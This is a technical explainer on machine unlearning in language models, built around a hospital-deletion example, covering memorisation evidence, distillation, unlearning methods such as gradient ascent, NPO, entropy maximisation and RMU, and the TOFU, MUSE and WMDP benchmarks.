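# Machine unlearning in language models and the influence that survives in distilled models

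## What it means to remove one record from a language model

Machine unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015 for systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly", as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). Most of the early work was concerned with privacy law, where a person asks a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it. Data lineages have since become harder to deal with because developers now routinely use one language model to make another.

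A hospital group might train a language model on its clinical notes, including one that records a patient's HIV diagnosis, and then use that model to train a smaller one that is cheap enough to run in its clinics. If the patient later asks the group to delete the note, it can delete the file quickly, but the note has already influenced the first model and, through it, the second.

### How a single note leaves a trace

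A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these scores into probabilities for what comes next. In training, the developer runs the model on real text and adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the scores, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training lowers the loss

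$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each gradient step adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on a small batch of texts. If a patient's note is in the batch, the step makes its particular sequence of name, date and diagnosis slightly more probable. Later steps on other texts overwrite part of the change. The model never stores the note in one place as a database would, so there is no entry to look up and erase.

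*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one exposure to a document changes a language model. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and their order. They re-ran a late stage of its training, 50 billion tokens long, with 7,814 documents swapped in. They chose each document by coin flip from a pair of similar source, length and difficulty, and compared the result with the institute's own run, which was identical except for the swapped passages. Among the 4,832 pairs in which the documents were new to the model and the chosen one was inserted once, the exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in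 85% of pairs.

The trace is real but faint, and it varies a lot between documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, the comparison detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. The trace also fades with further training, and documents inserted early in the stage kept at most about a fifth of their initial gain by the end.

A patient's record probably leaves a stronger mark on a model than the average document in that experiment. Clinicians habitually copy text forward from one note to the next, and when Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers several times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.16 nats per token at eight. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matched models with and without inserted passages, on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and found that a text appearing once leaves a stronger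 mark on models trained on the smaller corpus. A hospital's archive is much smaller than either. The effect also depends on the text itself. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) sorts texts partly by how far the loss on each one falls after a single gradient step, and sets apart those with a loss below 0.1 per token before fine-tuning. A model has more to learn from an unusual surname next to a diagnosis than from a stock phrase such as "negative for chest pain".

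The closest real counterpart to the hospital's model is in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers continued training a general model with nine billion weights on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients, going through the notes three times. They then prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth, visit date, provider and practice, details that might appear on an appointment reminder. In 95.9% of cases, the generated note contained at least one run of 30 tokens copied from that patient's records. They also scored how well the output separated patients who had a diagnosis from patients who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For HIV, the score was 0.82 for patients whose notes were in the training data and 0.32 lower, about chance, for matched patients whose notes were not.

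These figures come from a deliberately severe setting, in which the notes still contained names and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis. Of the copied tokens, 36% were harmless template text. Ronaghi and colleagues present the results as evidence that such leakage can happen and make no claim about how common it is. Smaller training sets can also leak. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records for diagnosis and counted 3,192 items of protected health information in the text the models regenerated.

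### The model that never saw the note

The full training data $D$ consists of the forget set $F$, whose influence has to be removed, and the retain set $R$, which is everything else. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on $R$ alone, by the same procedure, so it shows what the model would be like if it had never seen $F$. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the changed model matches this reference.

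Choosing $F$ for the patient takes some care, because the target record is one note but its contents may be repeated in others. In the corpus that Ronaghi and colleagues used, patients had about 14 notes each, and 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient recurred in several of that patient's notes. If $F$ held only the original note, the copies would stay in the retain set, and the retrained reference would learn the diagnosis from them.

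Training is random because the starting weights and the order of the texts vary from run to run, so retraining without the record could produce many different models. Closely matching any one of them would therefore be the wrong test of unlearning. Banaei and colleagues compared two official runs that used the same data in a different order. On documents that neither run had trained on, the average difference between the runs was almost zero, but the difference for a single document had a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token, a third of the average effect of inserting a document.

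The formal definitions compare spreads. An exact method produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining on $R$ would. An approximate method only has to come close, under some stated measure of distance. One common version, borrowed from the privacy literature, uses two small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] + \delta,$$

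and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 1.1 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, stress that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish exactness. Nor does deleting the source record, which leaves anything already derived from it as it was.

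Retraining on $R$ is exact, but repeating it for every deletion request takes far too much compute for a large model. Most methods therefore adjust the existing weights to approximate the retrained model.

### Deleting data and removing knowledge

"Unlearning" can also mean removing knowledge regardless of which documents taught it. If a developer wants a model to lose its knowledge of how to make a pathogen, removing half of the relevant documents achieves little when the other half is enough to teach it. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the first aim "untraining", which reverses the effect of training on a specific forget set. The reference is a model retrained without that set. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the listed examples represent, with a reference model retrained without any examples of the concept, including unlisted ones.

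Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, make nearly the same distinction but apply the term "machine unlearning" to the opposite category. They want it to mean only the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, judged against retraining. They would use other names for training a model to refuse certain questions, lowering the probability of certain answers, overwriting a fact or filtering the output. The label matters less than what both papers say about evidence. A model that refuses every question about the patient scores perfectly on a test that counts disclosures, but it may still be very different from the retrained reference.

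The patient's request is for deletion of data, and Triantafillou and colleagues use privacy requests as their main example of untraining. Nobody wants the hospital's model to lose its knowledge of HIV. What should go is the difference that this patient's record made. A score due to Feldman, which they quote, puts a number on the difference:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained on } D] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained on } D \text{ without } x].$$

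Suppose models trained with the note complete its diagnosis correctly 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 30% of the time, by predicting the diagnosis from the medication list. The difference, a score of 0.6, is the note's own influence. The remaining 30 percentage points come from other people's notes and general medical knowledge, and a perfect deletion would preserve them. If the score were close to zero, the correct way to untrain the note would be to leave the model unchanged.

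Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still give the "forgotten" answer when the same information is elsewhere in the retain set, and that it may make up a wrong answer where it used to give a right one. When Ronaghi and colleagues prompted their model with only public facts, such as age, sex and occupation, it recovered diagnoses no better for patients in the training data than for matched patients outside it. Its guesses were inferences about people with similar characteristics, and deleting one person's notes would not stop them. When the prompts included the appointment details, the average gap between the two groups was 0.22 on the same zero-to-one scale, and deletion should close that gap.

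If the harm to the patient comes from exposure, a reliable refusal seems good enough for a single model behind a single interface. Yoon and colleagues largely accept this where controlling outputs is the whole aim. The argument is much weaker when there is a second model, because a filter on the first model's answers does not change the weights of the smaller one in the clinics, which was trained before anyone installed the filter.

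### How one model is made from another

Developers usually make the smaller model by distillation, in which they train it, as the student, to imitate the outputs of a large model, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and standard form. They observed that a trained model's probabilities for the wrong answers are informative. For example, a model may give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The correct label is the same for both images, so it doesn't capture this difference.

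Numbers that small hardly affect the training loss, so the method first flattens the probabilities. The teacher's logits $z_i$ become probabilities through

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Say the hospital's model is completing a sentence and there are three candidate tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 0.

| Temperature | Logit 4 | Logit 2 | Logit 0 |
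|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The tokens stay in the same order at temperature 2, but the unlikely ones have enough probability for a student to learn from them. Such probabilities, computed from the logits, are called soft labels.

The student's loss measures how far its own probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's $p$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) writes out for a single token as

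$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v\,(\log p_v - \log q_v),$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. A student that gives the three tokens 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, against the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1, has a loss of about 0.18 nats. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) the full loss is the average of this quantity over all positions in the text, with teacher and student at the same temperature. Developers often add a second term that rewards the student for predicting the token that really came next. Once trained, the student runs at temperature 1.

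A student model can learn from soft labels about things that were missing from its own training examples. In an early experiment, Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits, and left every 3 out of the images they used to train the student. The student still got 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set right. After they adjusted a single number to correct its general bias against answering "3", it got 98.6% of them right. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. The result does not show how well a student would learn one patient's diagnosis, because clinical notes are very different from digits and a 3 is a whole category with thousands of examples.

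Soft distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, so it needs access to the teacher's logits. Many commercial models do not expose them (*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, 2026). In hard distillation, the developer instead collects text that the teacher generates and trains the student on it with the ordinary next-token loss.

Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues describe a public example of soft distillation, Apertus-v1.1, in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026). Their teacher was an open model with eight billion weights. They ran it once over 1.7 trillion tokens and stored its 256 highest probabilities at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 131,000, in an archive of roughly 1.5 petabytes. They then used the archive to train three students, with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights, on a loss that was 90% KL divergence and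 10% ordinary next-token prediction. Running the teacher took about 4% of the computation used to train it, which largely explains why developers build families like this.

The students' training text came from the last phase of the teacher's own training data, so if the patient's record was in it, the record would reach the students directly as well as through the teacher. Correcting the teacher later would not change the stored probabilities. Panferov and colleagues also released quantised copies, which store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The students and the quantised copies are all descendants of the eight-billion-weight model, as is anything else developers build from it, including fine-tuned copies and models trained on text it generated.

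Adapters are another common descendant, and a much lighter one. With LoRA, the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the developer freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of the base model and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ of size 4,096 by 8 and $A$ of size 8 by 4,096, the two matrices together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. After training, the developer can merge $BA$ into the weights, and can later subtract it to recover $W_0$. If the patient's note was only ever in the adapter's training data, subtracting $BA$ restores a base model that was not trained on the note. If the note was in the base model's training data, its influence is in $W_0$, which every adapter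 for that model uses.

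## How unlearning methods change a model's weights

An approximate unlearning method starts from the model that learned the patient's note and trains it a little further, with a loss meant to weaken the note's influence. Most methods minimise a sum of two terms,

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; F) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$ sets how firmly the developer protects everything else. The retain term is usually the ordinary next-token loss on a sample of the retain set, or a KL divergence that keeps the model's predictions on that sample close to the original ones. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

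The forget term would ideally measure the distance to the retrained reference, but a developer who had that model would not need to unlearn anything. Each method therefore uses its own target, such as a very low probability for the note or complete uncertainty about every word in it. A retrained model would show neither, and this difference causes much of what goes wrong with these methods.

### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

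The simplest method runs training backwards. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, credit Jang and colleagues with first posing the unlearning problem for language models and proposing gradient ascent as the answer. If $p$ is the model's current probability for a forget text, the forget loss is

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log p,$$

which is the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped. One update takes the step that would have taught the model the note and applies it in reverse, so that each token of the note becomes a little less probable given the tokens before it.

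In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it shrinks as the model learns. Gradient ascent flips the gradient's sign but keeps its size, so the updates grow as the model forgets. The factor rises from 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.99 at a probability of 0.01, and the loss has no minimum where the updates would stop. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simple logistic model that gradient ascent moves away from its starting point at a steady rate for as long as it runs. The paper also reports the consequence in language models, which it calls catastrophic collapse, where general ability drops to zero and the model produces gibberish.

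They measured this on TOFU, a benchmark that nearly all the later papers also use. It has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Retraining without those authors takes little compute at this scale, so researchers can compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a test for a difference in how the two models rate right and wrong answers about the removed authors. A value near 1 means the test found no difference, and a value below 0.05 means it found one. "Model utility" scores the unlearned model's answers to other questions.

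On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then quickly got worse. Stopping early would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicts when to stop. A hospital would have to choose the step without a reference model to check against.

Gradient difference adds the retain term to gradient ascent, which improves utility more than it improves forgetting. With a seven-billion-weight model and 5% of the authors to remove, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured a utility of 0.00 after gradient ascent and 0.56 after gradient difference, against 0.62 for the original model. Forget quality was below $10^{-8}$ for both methods. The retain term can also fail to preserve utility, because its weight is fixed and it competes with a forget term that can fall without limit. On a benchmark that removes the text of the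 Harry Potter books, *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) found that the model scored 0.004 after gradient difference on the knowledge it should have kept, against 0.687 for the retrained reference.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) in 2024 as a way of slowing the ascent down. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO drops the preferred answers and puts the forget text in the place of the rejected ones. With $q$ for the original model's probability of the text and $b$ for a positive constant, the loss is

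$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{b}\right).$$

It cannot fall below zero. Since $q$ is fixed, differentiating with respect to $\log p$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{NPO}}}{\partial \log p} = \frac{2}{b}\cdot\frac{b\,(p/q)^b}{1+(p/q)^b} = \frac{2p^b}{p^b+q^b}.$$

For gradient ascent, the same derivative is 1. An NPO update is therefore a gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the text becomes less probable than it was at the start. Initially $p = q$ and the weight is 1. With $b = 0.1$, the weight is about 0.24 once $p/q$ has fallen to $e^{-20}$. In the logistic model, the shrinking weight slows the drift from a steady rate to a logarithmic one. As $b$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

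These probabilities are for the whole text, so small effects per token add up in something as long as a clinical note. The average effect of one exposure in Banaei and colleagues' experiment would add up to about 4.4 nats over 200 tokens. After NPO has removed those 4.4 nats, its weight with $b = 0.1$ is still 0.78. The weight depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, and the formula doesn't include where the retrained reference would be. Dong and colleagues ran NPO for longer on a corpus of news or book text and found that the model hardly changed at first, then briefly unlearned, then collapsed.

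Fan and colleagues traced other problems to the dependence on $q$. Because the weight is close to 1 for every text in the first pass, NPO begins as gradient ascent and does some of the same damage. It also treats texts unevenly. On the 5% task it reached a forget quality of 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half. Their variant, SimNPO, removes the original model from the loss and divides by length. For a text of $n$ tokens with a typical (geometric mean) probability of $\bar p$ per token, the weight becomes

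$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,b}}{1+\bar p^{\,b}}.$$

With $b = 1$, a typical probability of 0.9 gives a weight of $0.95/n$, and 0.1 gives $0.18/n$. The method now gives more weight to texts to which the model still assigns a high probability, whatever their original probability was.

In Fan and colleagues' comparison, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and NPO 0.79, both with a utility just under 0.6. The result has not carried over well to newer models. On the same 5% task with an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, measured a forget quality of 0.04 for SimNPO and 0.24 for NPO. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that SimNPO had barely any effect on a one-billion-weight model, which still gave the removed answers an average probability of 0.85, against 0.13 for the retrained reference. These methods are so sensitive to their settings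 that a ranking from one model is weak evidence about another.

Hospitals would also get deletion requests one after another. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, simulated this by removing 1% of the TOFU authors at a time, and the model's utility under NPO fell to nearly zero within a few rounds. Each round used the previous round's output as its "original" model, which reset the weight to 1. Measuring every round against the first model fixed the problem, but it requires the developer to keep a model that still contains all the data people asked to have deleted.

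### Entropy maximisation

Lowering one token's probability does not determine which other tokens gain it. In the earlier three-token example, an update that suppresses the most likely token could move nearly all of its probability to the second, leaving the model just as confident as before. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) raises this objection to gradient ascent and, like earlier work, trains the model to be uncertain instead.

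 Entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_v P_v \log P_v$, measures that uncertainty, and it is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.

Yuan and colleagues proposed the version that later papers build on. At each position of the forget text, their loss is the KL divergence from the model's distribution $P$ to the uniform distribution $U$ over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,U) = \log V - H(P).$$

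An update makes the model's predictions more uniform at every token in the note, and the loss reaches its minimum of zero when they are completely uniform. Gradient ascent has no such minimum. Yuan and colleagues tested the method by making a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights forget 20 real people. Accuracy on a general trivia test fell from 0.51 to 0.49. It fell to 0.07 with gradient ascent and a retain term, and to zero with NPO and a retain term.

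A flat distribution matches the behavior of an untrained model, whereas the retrained reference has learned English and medicine from everyone else's notes and would still assign a high probability to "pain" after "negative for chest". Yuan and colleagues depart from the reference on purpose. They found that a model retrained without the removed TOFU authors gave plausible but invented answers to 74% of the questions about them, and they argue that a company should not want such answers after a deletion request. Departing from the reference for this reason is a reasonable product decision, but it abandons the standard that a model should behave as though the record had never been in its training data.

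Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' method, BLADE, limits the excess by setting a threshold. Its forget loss at each position is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \tau \log V - H(P)\bigr),$$

with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, so a token stops contributing once the model is uncertain enough about it. If $V$ is 128,000 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the updates stop when the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among about 360 equally likely tokens. That is still far more doubt than a retrained model would have about "pain".

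On the 5% TOFU task, BLADE scored 0.80 on a composite of utility and forgetting. The next-best method in the comparison scored 0.74, and the retrained reference scored 0.68. BLADE gave the removed answers an average probability of 0.015, compared with 0.127 for the reference. The composite score rises as this probability falls, so a method that outscores retraining has removed more than the data's own influence.

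### Representation misdirection

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for the next layer to work on. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on these instead of the output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method, under the name CUT, to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. With $h(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, the two losses are

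$$L_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h(x_R) - h_{\text{orig}}(x_R) \rVert^2.$$

Here $u$ is a random direction, fixed before training starts, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. An update moves the activations for forget texts towards this arbitrary point and keeps those for retain texts where they were in the original model. The later layers then receive noise in place of the content they need. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU takes little compute because it changes only a small part of the network. It also argues that the noise does not depend on which features of the activations carry the unwanted material, so knowledge that shares those features is damaged too.

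The developer has to choose $c$ and the layer by trial. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive variant that sets $c$ in proportion to the length of each text's original activations. Kim and colleagues questioned whether any single layer can be right. They took a model retrained without 5% of the TOFU authors, ran it on questions about those authors, and replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model. The retrained model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own and 100% with the transplanted activations. The answer was therefore already present at an intermediate layer, and even a model that had never seen the authors could turn it into words. The layer at which this became possible varied widely between tokens.

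TULIP finds that layer separately for each token. It then trains the activations there to be perpendicular to the vector that the model uses to compute the correct token's logit, which removes the part of the activations that points to the answer. This disturbs the activations much less than RMU's random target does. LUNAR also works on activations, but steers them towards those that produce a refusal.

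| Method | Forget quality, 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed | Utility, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

TULIP is the strongest method here by a wide margin, but LUNAR scored higher, 0.37 to 0.16, on a three-billion-weight model with 10% of the data removed. The first column is the most relevant to the patient because it covers the removal of 1% of TOFU, which is only two authors and 40 questions. However, it does little to distinguish the methods, since they all pass the 0.05 threshold at that size and the scores for RMU and LUNAR varied by about 0.3 between runs.

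### Distillation as a tool of forgetting

Some methods use distillation to make a model forget. The student is the model that needs correcting, and the developer trains it to imitate a teacher whose predictions on the forget set are deliberately wrong or uninformative. The clinics' smaller model, by contrast, imitated an unaltered teacher, so it could pick up any information about the note in that teacher's probabilities.

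UNDIAL, the method of Dong and colleagues, makes the teacher from a frozen copy of the original model. At each position of the forget text, it subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the token that really came next, converts the logits to probabilities and trains the student to match them. SHRED, which Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, introduced, removes the true token from the teacher's distribution altogether, but only at selected positions. For the three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, where the first is the one in the note, the student's targets would be:

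| Target | Logit 4 | Logit 2 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| UNDIAL with $\gamma = 3$ | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| SHRED, at a selected position | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The targets stay fixed during training, so the updates shrink as the student reaches them. Dong and colleagues tested the effect on a model with 125 million weights that had memorised passages from its training data. At settings that roughly halved the copying, UNDIAL scored 0.67 and NPO 0.69 on MAUVE, a measure of the quality of generated text, compared with 0.72 for the original model. Doubling NPO's strength lowered its score to 0.03. UNDIAL still scored 0.45 when $\gamma$ was more than three times as large, and 0.44 when it was ten times as large.

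UNDIAL treats every token alike, including punctuation and stock phrases. SHRED selects only the tokens that the original model finds least probable. In a clinical note these would tend to be the surname, the date and the unusual diagnosis. At all other positions the student copies the original model's predictions unchanged, which protects its general ability without a retain set.

Hu and colleagues tested SHRED on the Hubble models, which Wei, Godbole and colleagues had trained with and without inserted passages. For inserted biographical facts, SHRED reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the original text from 1.00 to 0.113, close to the 0.119 of a model trained without them. NPO left the overlap at 0.964. SHRED hardly changed general ability. It did more damage on news articles, where it matched the retrained reference model on copying, at about 0.2, but scored 0.39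 on knowledge it should have kept, against 0.55 for the reference.

Both methods keep the teacher's relative probabilities for the remaining tokens. In the table, the second token is still about seven times as likely as the third, as in the original model. If the note contains "HIV" and the next most likely token is "AIDS", a student trained on these targets may give the diagnosis in another word. SHRED has a broader setting that also removes the most likely alternatives. But SHRED can suppress a token too much. Even if a model trained without the note would still predict the right diagnosis 30% of the time from the medication list, SHRED sets the target probability of that token to zero.

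Another approach is "Bad Teacher" unlearning, in which, as *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes it, the student learns from a competent teacher and an incompetent one. The incompetent teacher, which the student imitates on the forget set, can be a network with random weights. Such a network's predictions are close to uniform, so for a language model the target is much the same as in entropy maximisation, and the method has the same drawback. *RULER* (2026) tested a version with one random teacher on tabular data. It passed tests of the model's outputs but pushed the forgotten records unusually far from the retained ones inside the model.

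In *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026) create the teacher by prompting a frozen model to avoid a topic, then train the student to behave the same way without the prompt. They designed this method for concepts that a prompt can describe, and they distinguish it from removing individual entries, so it doesn't fit the patient's request.

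### Edits stored in an adapter

Any of these losses can train a low-rank adapter instead of the full weights, in which case the correction $BA$ contains all of the unlearning. BLADE uses such an adapter, and with rank-16 matrices on a seven-billion-parameter model, it trains about 0.2% of the parameters. It alternates between a few quick steps on the retain set and one smaller step on the forget set, and it raises the penalty for damaging performance on the retain set whenever the retain loss exceeds a set limit.

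The narrow adapter helps protect retained knowledge by limiting how much an aggressive forget loss can change. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues let BLADE adjust all the weights on the Harry Potter task, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.66 to 0.31. The adapter was not enough when the loss was unsuitable, however. With gradient ascent in place of the entropy loss, the score fell to 0.06, and with NPO the model still reproduced the books almost word for word. The full method kept working through four successive rounds of deletion from a set of news articles, while the strongest competitor led after one round but collapsed after two.

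Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe a different technique, which trains the adapter on the forget set in the ordinary way and then subtracts it. If $BA$ is what the model learns from the forget set, subtracting it from the base weights $W_0$ should give a model without that knowledge. This assumes that training on the forget set again changes the weights in the same direction as the first time, when the model was at a different stage of training. Fan and colleagues tried the equivalent subtraction with full sets of weights, and it did badly. The score for verbatim copying rose from 58 to 77 on news articles and stayed above 99 on the Harry Potter books.

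An adapter also leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider this convenient because a developer can undo a mistake by switching the adapter off. However, the note's influence remains in $W_0$ for anyone who has the file.

Whichever loss the hospital group chooses, the procedure runs the forget set through one model and changes that model's weights, or an adapter attached to them. The smaller model in the clinics has its own weights, which the group set by training it on the first model's outputs. None of these losses includes the smaller model's weights, so the procedure doesn't change them. It also doesn't change quantised copies of the first model, archives of its probabilities, or text it has already written. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against treating results from one saved version of a model as proof that the data's influence has gone from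 a whole deployed system.

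## How forgetting is tested, and what the tests miss

If the hospital group runs one of these methods on its first model, it has no retrained model to compare the result with, so it can't directly check whether the method worked. Researchers therefore test methods on small problems where retraining takes little compute, and hope that the results carry over. They have also devised tests that need no retrained model, though these measure something slightly different from the note's influence.

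### Benchmarks that use questions and answers

TOFU is one such problem, because its authors are invented and the retain set can't supply the answers about them. Its main score, forget quality, is a p-value based on a "truth ratio" for each question. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes this ratio as a comparison of the model's probabilities for altered, wrong answers with its probability for a paraphrase of the right one. If the typical probability per token is 0.2 for the wrong answers and 0.4 for the right one, the ratio is 0.5. If the model knows nothing about the author, the ratio should be close to 1. The p-value comes from comparing the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with their distribution in the retrained one. The test is more likely to miss a real difference with the 40 questions of the 1% task than with the 400 of the 10% task.

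MUSE, introduced by Shi and colleagues, tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books against six criteria. Three concern the removed text: the model should not reproduce it word for word or answer questions about its contents, and a membership test should not show that it was in the training data. The fourth is that the model keeps its performance on other data. The last two are that the method keeps working when the forget set is large and when removal requests arrive one after another. Testing copying and knowledge separately is useful for a clinical note, because a model can stop reproducing the note and still give the diagnosis when asked.

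WMDP is a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on the weapons-related knowledge that RMU's developers wanted to remove. Researchers run it on an ordinary released model before and after unlearning, along with a general-knowledge exam to check for damage. It has no list of training documents to remove and no retrained reference model. In Xu and colleagues' survey, the lowest average score on the biology and cyber questions for a model that kept at least 95% of its general-knowledge score is 35.1%. Guessing would give 25%. WMDP is a reasonable test of whether a subject has been removed, but it can't isolate what one document contributed.

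Until recently, researchers tested each method with separate code and on different benchmarks. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) puts TOFU, MUSE and WMDP into one suite with nine methods and 16 measures, and any measure can be used with any benchmark. The paper compares eight methods on TOFU, with 27 rounds of tuning for each. In the results below, a higher forgetting score means less knowledge of the removed authors, and the privacy score combines four membership tests. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so a single low value pulls it down sharply.

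| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Gradient difference scores 0.97 for forgetting, far above the retrained reference's 0.31. It makes the model's answers about the removed authors so abnormal that membership tests can identify those authors. Without the privacy column, gradient difference would move from last place to first. Privacy is the only column that a developer can't tune for in practice, because the tests need a retrained model. Dorna and colleagues left it out of their own tuning for that reason, and they report that how settings are chosen can change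 the ranking considerably.

A newer comparison, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026), tested eleven methods on TOFU and MUSE for forgetting, retention, resistance to membership tests and auditability. No method passed on all four. With 10% of the TOFU authors removed, NPO passed on resistance to membership tests but failed on retention, whereas Dorna and colleagues gave it 0.06 for privacy and 0.99 for utility. The two groups measured these properties differently, so their verdicts depend on the measures as well as the methods.

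Auditability is meant to give the person who requested deletion some evidence that it happened. For each text, the provider computes the average drop in log-probability per token from the original model to the unlearned one, then checks whether this drop separates the forget set from the retain set. A large drop proves that the provider changed how the model treats the text, but not that the model now resembles one never trained on it. A method that forgets far too much would also score very well on this test.

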